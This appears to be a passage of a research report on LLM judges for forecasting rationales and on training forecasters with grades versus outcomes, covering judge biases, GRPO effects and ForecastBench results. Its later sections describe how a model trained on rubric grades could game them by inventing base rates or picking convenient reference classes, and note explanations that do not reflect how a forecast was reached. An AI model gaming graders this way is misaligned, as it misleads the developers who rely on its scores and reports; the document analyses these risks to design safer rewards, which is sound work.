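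In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an LLM judge compared arguments that other models had written for and against their own prior beliefs. It tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This complicates the idea that judges reward agreement, though the judge may not have shared the debaters' beliefs.

Opinions in a judge's prompt can also influence its verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with tools confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but still failed the work because a false note in the prompt had suggested a problem. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. A market price or crowd forecast shown next to a rationale could influence a judge in the same way.

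### Low forecasts

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and most short periods pass without the change. The base rate also falls as the deadline approaches. If a launch happens in 5 percent of quarters and the rate is constant, the chance of a launch in the final month of a quarter is about 1.7 percent.

Suppose a judge gives a base-rate rationale and a narrative 6 points each for their reasoning, then deducts a point for every 10 percentage points between the forecast and its own estimate. The grades depend on what the judge expects:

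| Judge's own estimate | Base-rate rationale, forecast 5% | Narrative, forecast 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The judge that expects a launch seems to mark down base-rate arguments, and the one that expects no launch seems to reward them, though neither is scoring the style of reasoning. On a question such as whether a ceasefire will last until March, where "yes" means no change, the base rate may give a high probability. Rewording questions so that "yes" means no change would show whether a judge marks down low probabilities or forecasts of no change.

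Marking down a forecast for being far from one's own estimate isn't always unreasonable. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of f has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecast's expected Brier score is the variance of the outcome plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. The variance is the same for every forecaster, so if a judge puts the chance at 30 percent, then by its estimate a forecast of 5 percent will score 0.0625 worse on average than a forecast of 30 percent. If the true chance is 5 percent, the 30 percent forecast will do worse by that amount. Agreement with the judge is a useful sign of accuracy only when the judge forecasts well, and even then it doesn't show how the writer reasoned.

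A matched rewrite test avoids the problem, since both versions give the same forecast. Ordinary grading of rationales doesn't.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge's own answers usually contain its own forecasts, so a preference for its own writing can look like agreement with the conclusion. If the judge's answers are better, this preference can also look like good judgment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the second problem by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

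A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own by chance, which can look like self-preference. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40 percent of the time and another model's 36 percent of the time, only 4 percentage points can be self-preference. When the researchers repeated four well-known studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured effect, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance.

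Some self-preference may remain even when a judge follows a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges simply favour text that is easy for them to predict. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means none) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark.

Judges may also prefer LLM writing in general. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and LLMs that made the same main argument in a public debate. An LLM judge of argument quality preferred the LLM's essay in 96.2 percent of debates. When it compared only the main arguments, it preferred the LLM's version in 62.7 percent. Most of the preference therefore came from the rest of the essay, which may have been better written. If people wrote the base-rate rationales in a test and an LLM wrote the narratives,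 the judge could prefer the narratives for reasons unrelated to base rates.

The same judge preferred essays with common arguments to those with rare ones in about 62 percent of debates. This preference could hurt base-rate arguments, since GPT-4o found Statistical Reasoning in far fewer ACE rationales than Causal Reasoning. But the comparison is loose because the debate study looked at particular arguments about debate topics rather than kinds of reasoning.

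To separate self-preference from agreement, researchers could give a judge four base-rate rationales on each question. The judge's own model and another model would each generate one rationale supporting the judge's forecast and one supporting a different forecast.

### Grading with hindsight

A known outcome can make weak reasoning look sound. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes a catalogue of judge biases that includes this error under the name "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the steps and attends only to whether the final result is correct. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives examples of LLM judges scoring students' maths too generously when the approach was plausible or the final answer was correct. In two cases, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score. The mistake would be worse with forecasts, because a single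 outcome is very little evidence about a probability, whereas a correct answer in maths is at least some evidence of sound steps.

The training data for GPT-4o, which scored the ACE rationales, may have included the fact that six-party talks with North Korea did not resume before 2014. This might have made a forecast of 2 percent look better supported than it was. Hindsight has more room to affect scores for patterns that call for judgment, such as Confirmation Bias, than scores for Statistical Reasoning. If it strengthened the link between the judgment-based scores and accuracy, it could have made base rates look less useful by comparison.

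The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated the probability of each outcome. In separate requests, they were told what had happened and asked to set it aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell slightly instead of rising.

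Sonnet's estimates were 3.93 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside than with it. This compares two prompts, so it doesn't show that knowing the outcome raised the estimates above the original forecasts.

Models find it harder to ignore outcomes they learned in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions resolved before the models' training data ended and others after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it removed only 48 percent of their advantage on the earlier questions. It removed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, the main subjects of the ACE tournament.

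The earlier questions could have been easier, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, had a score of 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

A judge's explanation might not reveal the leak. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8 percent of the answers from models trained to reason didn't mention later events. Yet those models had a larger remaining advantage on the earlier questions (0.097 Brier points) than the other models (0.067). The study tested forecasting, so the effect on grades could be larger or smaller.

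The Team Dynamics experiment best protects the EQM results against the possibility that the grader knew the outcomes, because its questions resolved in summer 2025. GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on such dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o that scored the ACE rationales. It normally denied knowing of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but described one on the correct date when told that its cutoff was that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. A model's release date is a firmer limit on what it could know, and the Team Dynamics questions resolved well after that too.

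The composite had similar results in Team Dynamics, where neither GPT-4o nor the raters could know the outcomes, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for the ACE correlations. Hindsight could still have raised them, which matters for the comparison with people. The ACE raters graded tips while the questions were open, and the composite beat them easily on single forecasts. In Team Dynamics, the raters did slightly better than the composite. Hindsight is one possible reason for the difference, as are the different questions and rating instructions.

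### Showing or hiding the forecast

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the information shown to a judge mattered more than which of three very differently priced judges was used. But when judges graded news summaries, showing them a correct summary alongside the original article undid most of the benefit of showing the article.

The EQM prompt from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues shows the judge the stated probability, which also lets the judge's own opinion affect the grade. The Forecast and Rationale Align pattern requires the uncertainty in the rationale to match "the magnitude of the forecast". A judge whose own estimate is far above a stated 5 percent could mark the rationale as misaligned only because it disagrees with the forecast. None of the six prompt variations removed the forecast, so the large weight on this pattern could reflect coherence between forecast and rationale,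 agreement with a well-informed model, or hindsight.

The ACE organisers hid the probability from their raters, which works better for some rationales than for others. Readers can work out a hidden 5 percent from "2 of the last 40 quarters", but a story about Kim Jong Un's motives usually reveals only the direction of the forecast. A judge whose own estimate differs from both forecasts might therefore mark down only the base-rate argument.

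One solution is to split the work into two separate requests. In the first, the judge grades the evidence without seeing the forecast. In the second, it reads the rationale and estimates what probability the writer had in mind. A program then compares that estimate with the stated forecast. If the judge infers 6 percent, a stated forecast of 5 percent fits the rationale and one of 40 percent does not, whatever the judge thinks of North Korea.

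The judge should also make its own forecast before it sees any rationale, so that developers can measure how much its agreement with a forecast affects its grades. They should make this a separate request too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores shown to a judge can influence its new ones, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning reduced the effect in the one case where the researchers tried them. A judge's own forecast could have a similar influence if the judge could still see it while grading.

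Developers can estimate the size of the agreement effect by comparing two judges with different expectations. Suppose one judge expects 5 percent and the other 30 percent, and both grade two rationales that reach those same figures from different but defensible reference classes. The first judge prefers the 5 percent rationale by 1.5 points, and the second prefers the 30 percent rationale by 1 point. If the judges would otherwise agree on the difference in quality between the rationales, the agreement effect is (1.5 + 1) / (2 × 25), or 0.05 points of grade for each percentage point of disagreement. Adjusting for it would add 1.75 points to the grade of a rationale 35 percentage points from the judge's own forecast. In practice, developers would estimate the effect from many questions and judges. The adjustment also removes useful information if the judge is a good forecaster, so it suits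 grades of reasoning better than predictions of accuracy.

Researchers may be able to run a similar check on people using the ACE records, because the raters had already forecast the same questions themselves. The check would test whether raters gave lower marks to tips from forecasters who disagreed with them.

The surest protection against hindsight is to grade rationales while the questions are still open and save the grades. For questions that have already resolved, developers can use a model released before the outcome was known, provided it has no access to later information. This condition rules out ordinary web search, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic.

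The question can also reveal the answer. One dataset of resolved questions includes the question of whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. A judge told in 2026 that this question has resolved can infer that the war happened, so the prompt shouldn't mention that a question has resolved.

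## Training forecasters with grades or with outcomes

If a judge neglects base rates, a model trained on its grades can learn to neglect them too, in every forecast it makes. Developers can train on outcomes instead, but outcomes are slow to arrive and depend heavily on luck.

### Three training signals

Suppose a model forecasts four times whether North Korea will launch a missile this quarter, each time giving a rationale and a probability.

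A developer who trains on outcomes waits for the quarter to end, uses the negative Brier score of each probability as the reward, and adjusts the model to make answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. The reward doesn't depend directly on the rationale, so base-rate arguments become more common only if the answers that contain them tend to end in better probabilities.

A developer who trains on grades sends the four answers to an LLM judge and uses its scores as the reward. The adjustment works the same way but can happen within minutes. The probability affects the reward only to the extent that the judge's instructions cover it.

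In imitation training, the judge selects acceptable answers and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. The model doesn't learn from rejected answers, or learn how much better one answer was than another. It will write mostly narratives if that is mostly what the judge accepts.

Developers can also use outcomes to choose which reasoning a model learns to imitate. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the market's, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Selecting reasoning by this rule alone favours extreme forecasts. If an event's true chance and its market price are both 8 percent, a forecast of 0 percent beats the market 92 percent of the time, while a forecast of 8 percent never does. Excluding forecasts too far from the market price would reduce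 the problem.

### Systems trained on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 software-generated questions. The model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if it gave no usable number.

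The researchers tested it on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. The average of seven runs of the best trained version scored 0.190, significantly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price scored 0.151, still well ahead of the trained model.

Outcome training can go wrong in a way that matters for base rates. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true chance of an event is 8 percent and the group contains two answers, 0 percent and 8 percent.

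| | Event doesn't happen (92%) | Event happens (8%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for the answer "0", with division | +1 | −1 | +0.84 |
| Signal for the answer "0", without division | +0.0032 | −0.0768 | −0.0032 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the many small gains, and the model learns to forecast 8 percent. The division makes the large loss count no more than a small gain, so the model learns to forecast 0. Turtel and colleagues saw this happen when they used standard GRPO with no other safeguards. The model put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they removed the division, the figure fell to 7.9 percent, though the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched into Chinese.

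Chandak and colleagues object to yes-or-no questions because even bad reasoning has about an even chance of being right. They had LLMs write about 52,000 questions with short answers from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. The Brier part of the reward was

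1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

With a reward based only on the Brier score, a model gains little by guessing on hard questions. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.0025 if the model states that chance honestly, while "Unknown" with a probability of 0 earns nothing. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average reward for the 5 percent guess to 0.0525, and the model trained with this addition answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time. It was also more accurate than the Brier-only model, and its Brier score on the validation questions was as good. On 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025, the final model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

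More recent systems also learn how to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. Its attempted searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, the agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. If these are ordinary Brier scores, answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, better than both, so the result mostly shows how hard the questions were. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on live questions as they resolve, and the model's forecasts improved over eight days. *AlphaBet* (2026) has an agent forecast the same event on several dates, then uses the outcome to train it on all of those forecasts.

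These results are about accuracy and don't show whether outcome training makes a model use base rates more often. Researchers could test this by running a pattern scorer on the model's rationales before and after training.

### Systems trained on grades

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecasting agent called DeepForecaster without using outcomes. The agent researches a question in stages. After each stage it writes its evidence, its current probabilities and its next steps in a notebook, then discards the raw search results. An LLM judge, GLM-5.2, grades each stage from 0 to 2 on fifteen items, three each for search, evidence, inference, probability and the notebook. The reward is the total divided by 30. Certain serious faults, including a fabricated or untraceable fact, set the reward to −1.

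Two of the items directly concern reference-class arguments. One credits a forecast for anchoring its probability in "a relevant base rate", a market or consensus figure, or an explicit breakdown into scenarios. The other requires the forecast to explain how present evidence could produce the outcome, and penalizes it for treating a similar past result as the answer without linking that result to the present case.

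Full marks on one item are worth 1/15, or about 0.067, of reward. The argument "This has happened in 2 of the last 40 quarters, so 5 percent" should earn full marks on the base-rate item but could get none on the causal item. A narrative that divides the future into scenarios could earn full marks on both, and so could the base-rate argument if it added a sentence on why the present quarter resembles the past ones. The causal item may be aimed mainly at forecasters who copy a single past result, such as last year's winner. Even so, the rubric never gives a base rate more credit than its alternatives.

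Chai and colleagues used imitation learning before reinforcement learning. They collected the agent's work on 1,646 questions, and GLM-5.2 removed any attempt that contained invented facts, contradicted its sources or confused events or dates. The selection did not depend on whether the forecast came true. They then trained on grades for another 680 questions, using two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket.

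| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with the notebook | n/a | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After imitation and grades (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After imitation and grades (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | n/a | 0.134 |

The PPO version beat GPT-5.5 and the other large models in the comparison on both sets of questions. So a model can learn to forecast much better from grades that don't depend on the outcome. But none of the versions was trained on outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on grades or on outcomes works better. With 126 questions, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

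The same rubric didn't always help. In one setup, the researchers dropped the notebook and the imitation stage and gave one grade for the agent's whole attempt. PPO then made the model slightly worse than the untrained version on the Polymarket questions, while GRPO made it considerably better.

Chai and colleagues' argument against training on outcomes also counts against training on grades. They checked 150 attempts by leading models at 30 questions for errors such as overstated evidence or unsupported jumps in probability. Attempts with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as attempts without. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result means that finding an error in the reasoning barely helped predict whether the forecast would be right. Thirty questions are too few to settle the matter, and counting right and wrong answers may miss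 differences in the probabilities the models assigned.

The researchers told their judge not to reward length for its own sake, but the agent's output still grew by 13.9 percent with PPO and 24.3 percent with GRPO. The added text could be useful reasoning or a sign of the length bias found in other judges. The GRPO version, which wrote more, had worse Brier scores than the PPO version on ForecastBench and Polymarket but did better on FutureX, the benchmark on which they measured length.

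A forecasting system from the company UniPat AI uses rubrics chosen to match accuracy. According to Machine Heart's article *Echo*, LLMs propose rubrics, and the company refines them separately for each subject until the ranking of models by grade matches their ranking by forecasting results as closely as possible. The article names two rubrics, "Precursor and External Catalyst Evaluation" and "Multi-Factor Causal Synthesis". Both sound closer to narrative analysis than to base rates, although the process could have produced base-rate rubrics if those had predicted accuracy better.

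That would be evidence against the suspicion that graders undervalue base rates, if the rubrics hold up on new data. If the search used only the leaderboard's 12 models, the best of 100 rubrics unrelated to accuracy would typically reach a rank correlation of about 0.7 by luck. Machine Heart doesn't mention testing the rubrics on models or questions not used in the search.

### ForecastBench standings

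ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Market questions come from forecasting platforms, and dataset questions come from series such as share prices and temperatures. It reports a Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50.

In April 2026, superforecasters led overall and scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the best AI, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. By July the gap had largely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among AI entries, and finds that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's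 system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In later reports, AI and top human forecasters are also close. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a separate Metaculus contest, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

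The standings don't show whether grades or outcomes train better forecasters. Cassi's system combines several models with a search pipeline, and in its account the institute doesn't attribute the system's success to either signal. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind Turtel and colleagues' study, has reported that its Foresight-v3 placed fourth, scoring 67.7 to the superforecasters' 69.3. Chai and colleagues submitted only the untrained model and the version trained by imitation to the official leaderboard. They used the published outcomes to score the versions trained on grades.

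Simple statistics also do well on this benchmark. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a baseline without an LLM. It gave the market price on market questions and the base rate for the question type on dataset questions. The baseline scored 69.9, and none of four leading entries, including Cassi's and an earlier Foresight model, did significantly better overall on the questions they shared with it. Murphy's own system scored 73.8, which was significantly better than the baseline.

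### When the grade outweighs accuracy

Developers can combine grades and outcomes. Turtel and colleagues, for example, could add a bonus for explanation quality to their Brier reward, as one of several safeguards against gibberish. The size of the bonus matters a great deal.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 8 percent. A base-rate rationale says 7 percent and gets a grade of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A narrative says 35 percent and gets 4.1. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0737 and 0.1465. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the grades are 0.55 and 0.775. The reward is

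reward = w × grade − (1 − w) × Brier score

where w is the weight on the grade.

| Weight on the grade | Base-rate rationale, 7% | Narrative, 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.074 | −0.147 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.113 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.314 |

The narrative wins once w exceeds

gap in Brier score / (gap in Brier score + gap in grade) = 0.0728 / (0.0728 + 0.225)

which is about 0.24. A developer might think of a weight of 0.3 as mostly rewarding accuracy, but here it makes the model worse. The reason is that grades spread over much of the range from 0 to 1, while the expected Brier scores of two reasonable forecasts seldom differ by more than a few hundredths.

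The threshold drops when the forecasts are closer together. If the narrative's forecast were 12 percent instead of 35, the gap in expected Brier score would be only 0.0015, and a weight of 0.7 percent on the grade would be enough to give the narrative the higher combined score. Each loss of accuracy is small, but training would push toward the narrative on every question where the judge grades it higher.

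A narrative that ends in a forecast of 7 percent would get both the higher grade and the lower Brier score, so it would beat either rationale at any weight above 0, provided the judge doesn't mark it down for a number that the narrative fails to support. A model that can arrive at 7 percent without writing out the base rate would then stay accurate but leave out the base-rate argument, and its explanation would have little to do with how it reached the number. If the model needs to write out the count to get the number right, its forecasts will also get worse.

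### Noise and delay

The main argument for grades is that a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. In the example, the event happens 8 percent of the time. When it does, the base-rate forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 and the narrative forecast gets 0.42. Lower scores are better, so training on that one outcome favours the worse forecast.

The error becomes rarer with more questions. Over ten separate questions of this kind, the narrative forecasts would have the better total score about 4 percent of the time, and over thirty questions, 0.8 percent of the time. Outcomes are noisy but unbiased, so a developer can reduce the noise with more data. More data doesn't reduce a judge's bias, so a judge that prefers the narrative by 0.9 points will still prefer it after a thousand questions.

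Outcomes also don't show where a forecast went wrong. DeepForecaster's PPO version writes about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, and a single Brier score would reward or punish all of them together, including a sound search that preceded a careless conclusion. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it.

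Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage can give the same average training signal as the outcome, with less noise. The proof assumes that each grade equals how much the stage changed the expected final reward. If a stage improves the expected Brier score from 0.10 to 0.08, its grade should be 0.02. An imperfect grade can still be better than the outcome if its errors are small enough compared with the noise it removes. The theorem doesn't cover a rubric with large errors, and the researchers describe the ideal grade as a theoretical target rather than a property of their rubric. A judge that gives too little credit for looking up a base rate violates the proof's assumption.

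Delay is a weaker objection to training on outcomes than it used to be, because developers can use questions that have already resolved. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that an agent can forecast as if on a past date and be scored immediately. This works only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes and the articles don't reveal them. Chandak and colleagues found that training made their model worse when they left hints of the answers in the questions.

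Where a good market price exists, it can also serve as a less noisy target. If the price implies a probability of 8 percent, rewarding closeness to that figure favours the forecast of 7 percent over the one of 35 percent, whatever the outcome. But the model then learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes.

### People judged on process or on results

Organisations also have to choose whether to judge their staff by their reasoning or their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, describes an experiment in which more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament were randomly assigned to be held accountable for their reasoning process, their accuracy, both, or neither.

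Forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge, which improved the accuracy of others who read their explanations. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

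This favours training forecasters on outcomes, though grades have a role when other people or models will use the rationales. The comparison between people and LLMs is loose, because people judged on accuracy could still choose to follow the guidelines they had learned, and nobody rewrote their habits after every question. A model in training lacks that independence, so a flawed grade could affect it more. It is also uncertain whether grades make rationales more useful to readers, since ratings of tips in the ACE tournament had almost no relation to whether the tips helped.

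### Gaming a rubric item for base rates

If a judge undervalues base rates, the obvious fix is to add a rubric item for them. Suppose the new item is worth 0.6 points in the earlier example. The base-rate rationale then rises from 3.2 to 3.8 while the narrative stays at 4.1, and the weight at which the narrative wins doubles from 0.24 to 0.49.

The model can undo this by adding a base rate to the narrative without changing the forecast. The narrative's grade rises to 4.7, the gap returns to 0.9 points, and the threshold falls back to 0.24. ACE forecasters graded on a checklist showed a mild form of this behaviour, as they wrote more base-rate language but became little more accurate. Whether a model does the same depends on how easily it can find a figure that suits its story.

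A forecaster trained on grades could invent a base rate. "Similar standoffs led to a launch in 7 of 20 cases" supports a forecast of 35 percent, and a judge without access to the record can't tell that the count is made up. DeepForecaster's penalty for fabricated facts would discourage this, because an invention that the judge catches earns −1. If an honest stage earns 0.70 and full marks on the base-rate item would add 0.067, inventing a count raises the expected reward only if the judge catches fewer than about 4 percent of inventions. However, a model that correctly remembers a base rate from its training but gives no source could also lose its whole reward.

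Choosing a convenient class is harder to prevent, because every figure can be true. Take these invented counts for North Korea:

| Reference class | Launches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All quarters in the last ten years | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Quarters with a joint military exercise nearby | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Quarters with an exercise and stalled talks | 2 of 6 | 33% |

A model that has already chosen a forecast of 35 percent can cite the last row, which looks more specific and better suited to the case. That row might be the right choice, but a model that tries many combinations of conditions will nearly always find a small class whose rate matches its forecast. The model reports only that class to the judge, not the ones it tried and dropped. Training would reward this behaviour even if nobody intended it, because answers with base rates that match their forecasts would get higher grades.

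### Safer ways to use grades

Developers can limit the damage by using grades only to screen out weak reasoning. A rationale that fails gets a reward of −1, and one that passes gets its negative Brier score, regardless of its grade. In the example, both rationales pass at a mark of 2.5, and the base-rate forecast then has the better expected accuracy. This suits the grades in ACE, which were mainly useful for identifying poor forecasts. But the pass mark has to be low. At 3.5, the judge would pass the narrative and reject the base-rate rationale, which would get −1 whatever the outcome, so the outcome could not correct the mistake. Developers should therefore compare how often sound base-rate arguments and sound narratives fail the screen.

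To catch invented base rates, a developer can require the model to name a database, a definition of the event and a range of dates. A program can then repeat the count, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether the figure is plausible. This is easiest for questions about share prices, earnings or weather, where the records are already well organized. For coups or failed negotiations, someone has to decide what counts as a case.

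An accurate base rate can still make forecasts worse. When Murphy gave an LLM without search tools the base rate for each type of dataset question, its Brier Index on those questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9. Murphy attributes the fall to base rates that were too general for individual questions. They hardly affected a system with search tools, which could find better data. Rewarding models for citing any verified base rate could therefore make some of them worse forecasters.

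To discourage the forecaster from choosing a convenient reference class, a separate model could propose several classes from the question alone, before the forecaster starts work. The forecaster would have to report the rate for each class and explain its preference. It could still argue for the class with the 33 percent rate, but the judge would also see the 7.5 and 17 percent rates. Counting how often the forecaster prefers the class whose rate is closest to its first guess would show whether it is choosing classes to fit that guess.

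The most general safeguard is to keep a grade only if it predicts accuracy on questions that weren't used to design the rubric. The test has to match how training uses the grade. GRPO compares several answers by one model to the same question, so a developer needs to know whether the better-graded of two such answers tends to have the better Brier score. A correlation across models, like those in Prophet Arena and Echo, doesn't establish that. Detecting a true correlation of 0.1 between the difference in grades and the difference in Brier scores takes nearly 800 pairs of answers, with each pair answering a different question.

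The developer can use the same data to set the grade's weight in the mixed reward. If each extra grade point goes with a Brier score that is 0.005 lower, the narrative's 0.9-point advantage corresponds to an improvement of 0.0045, far less than the 0.0728 it loses on accuracy. The grade's weight would then be about 0.02 instead of 0.3. If the grade does not predict accuracy, its weight is 0 and the developer can drop it.

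A grade that passes the test once may become less useful during training. The test used answers the model wrote before it was trained on the grade, and training rewards whatever raises the grade, whether or not it improves the forecast. Developers would need to repeat the test on newly resolved questions as training goes on, and give the grade less weight if its link to outcomes weakens. They can also report separate scores for the quality of outcomes, evidence and reasoning, as Chi and colleagues do. Separate scores make it easy to see when grades rise but Brier scores stay flat, which a single combined reward would record as progress.
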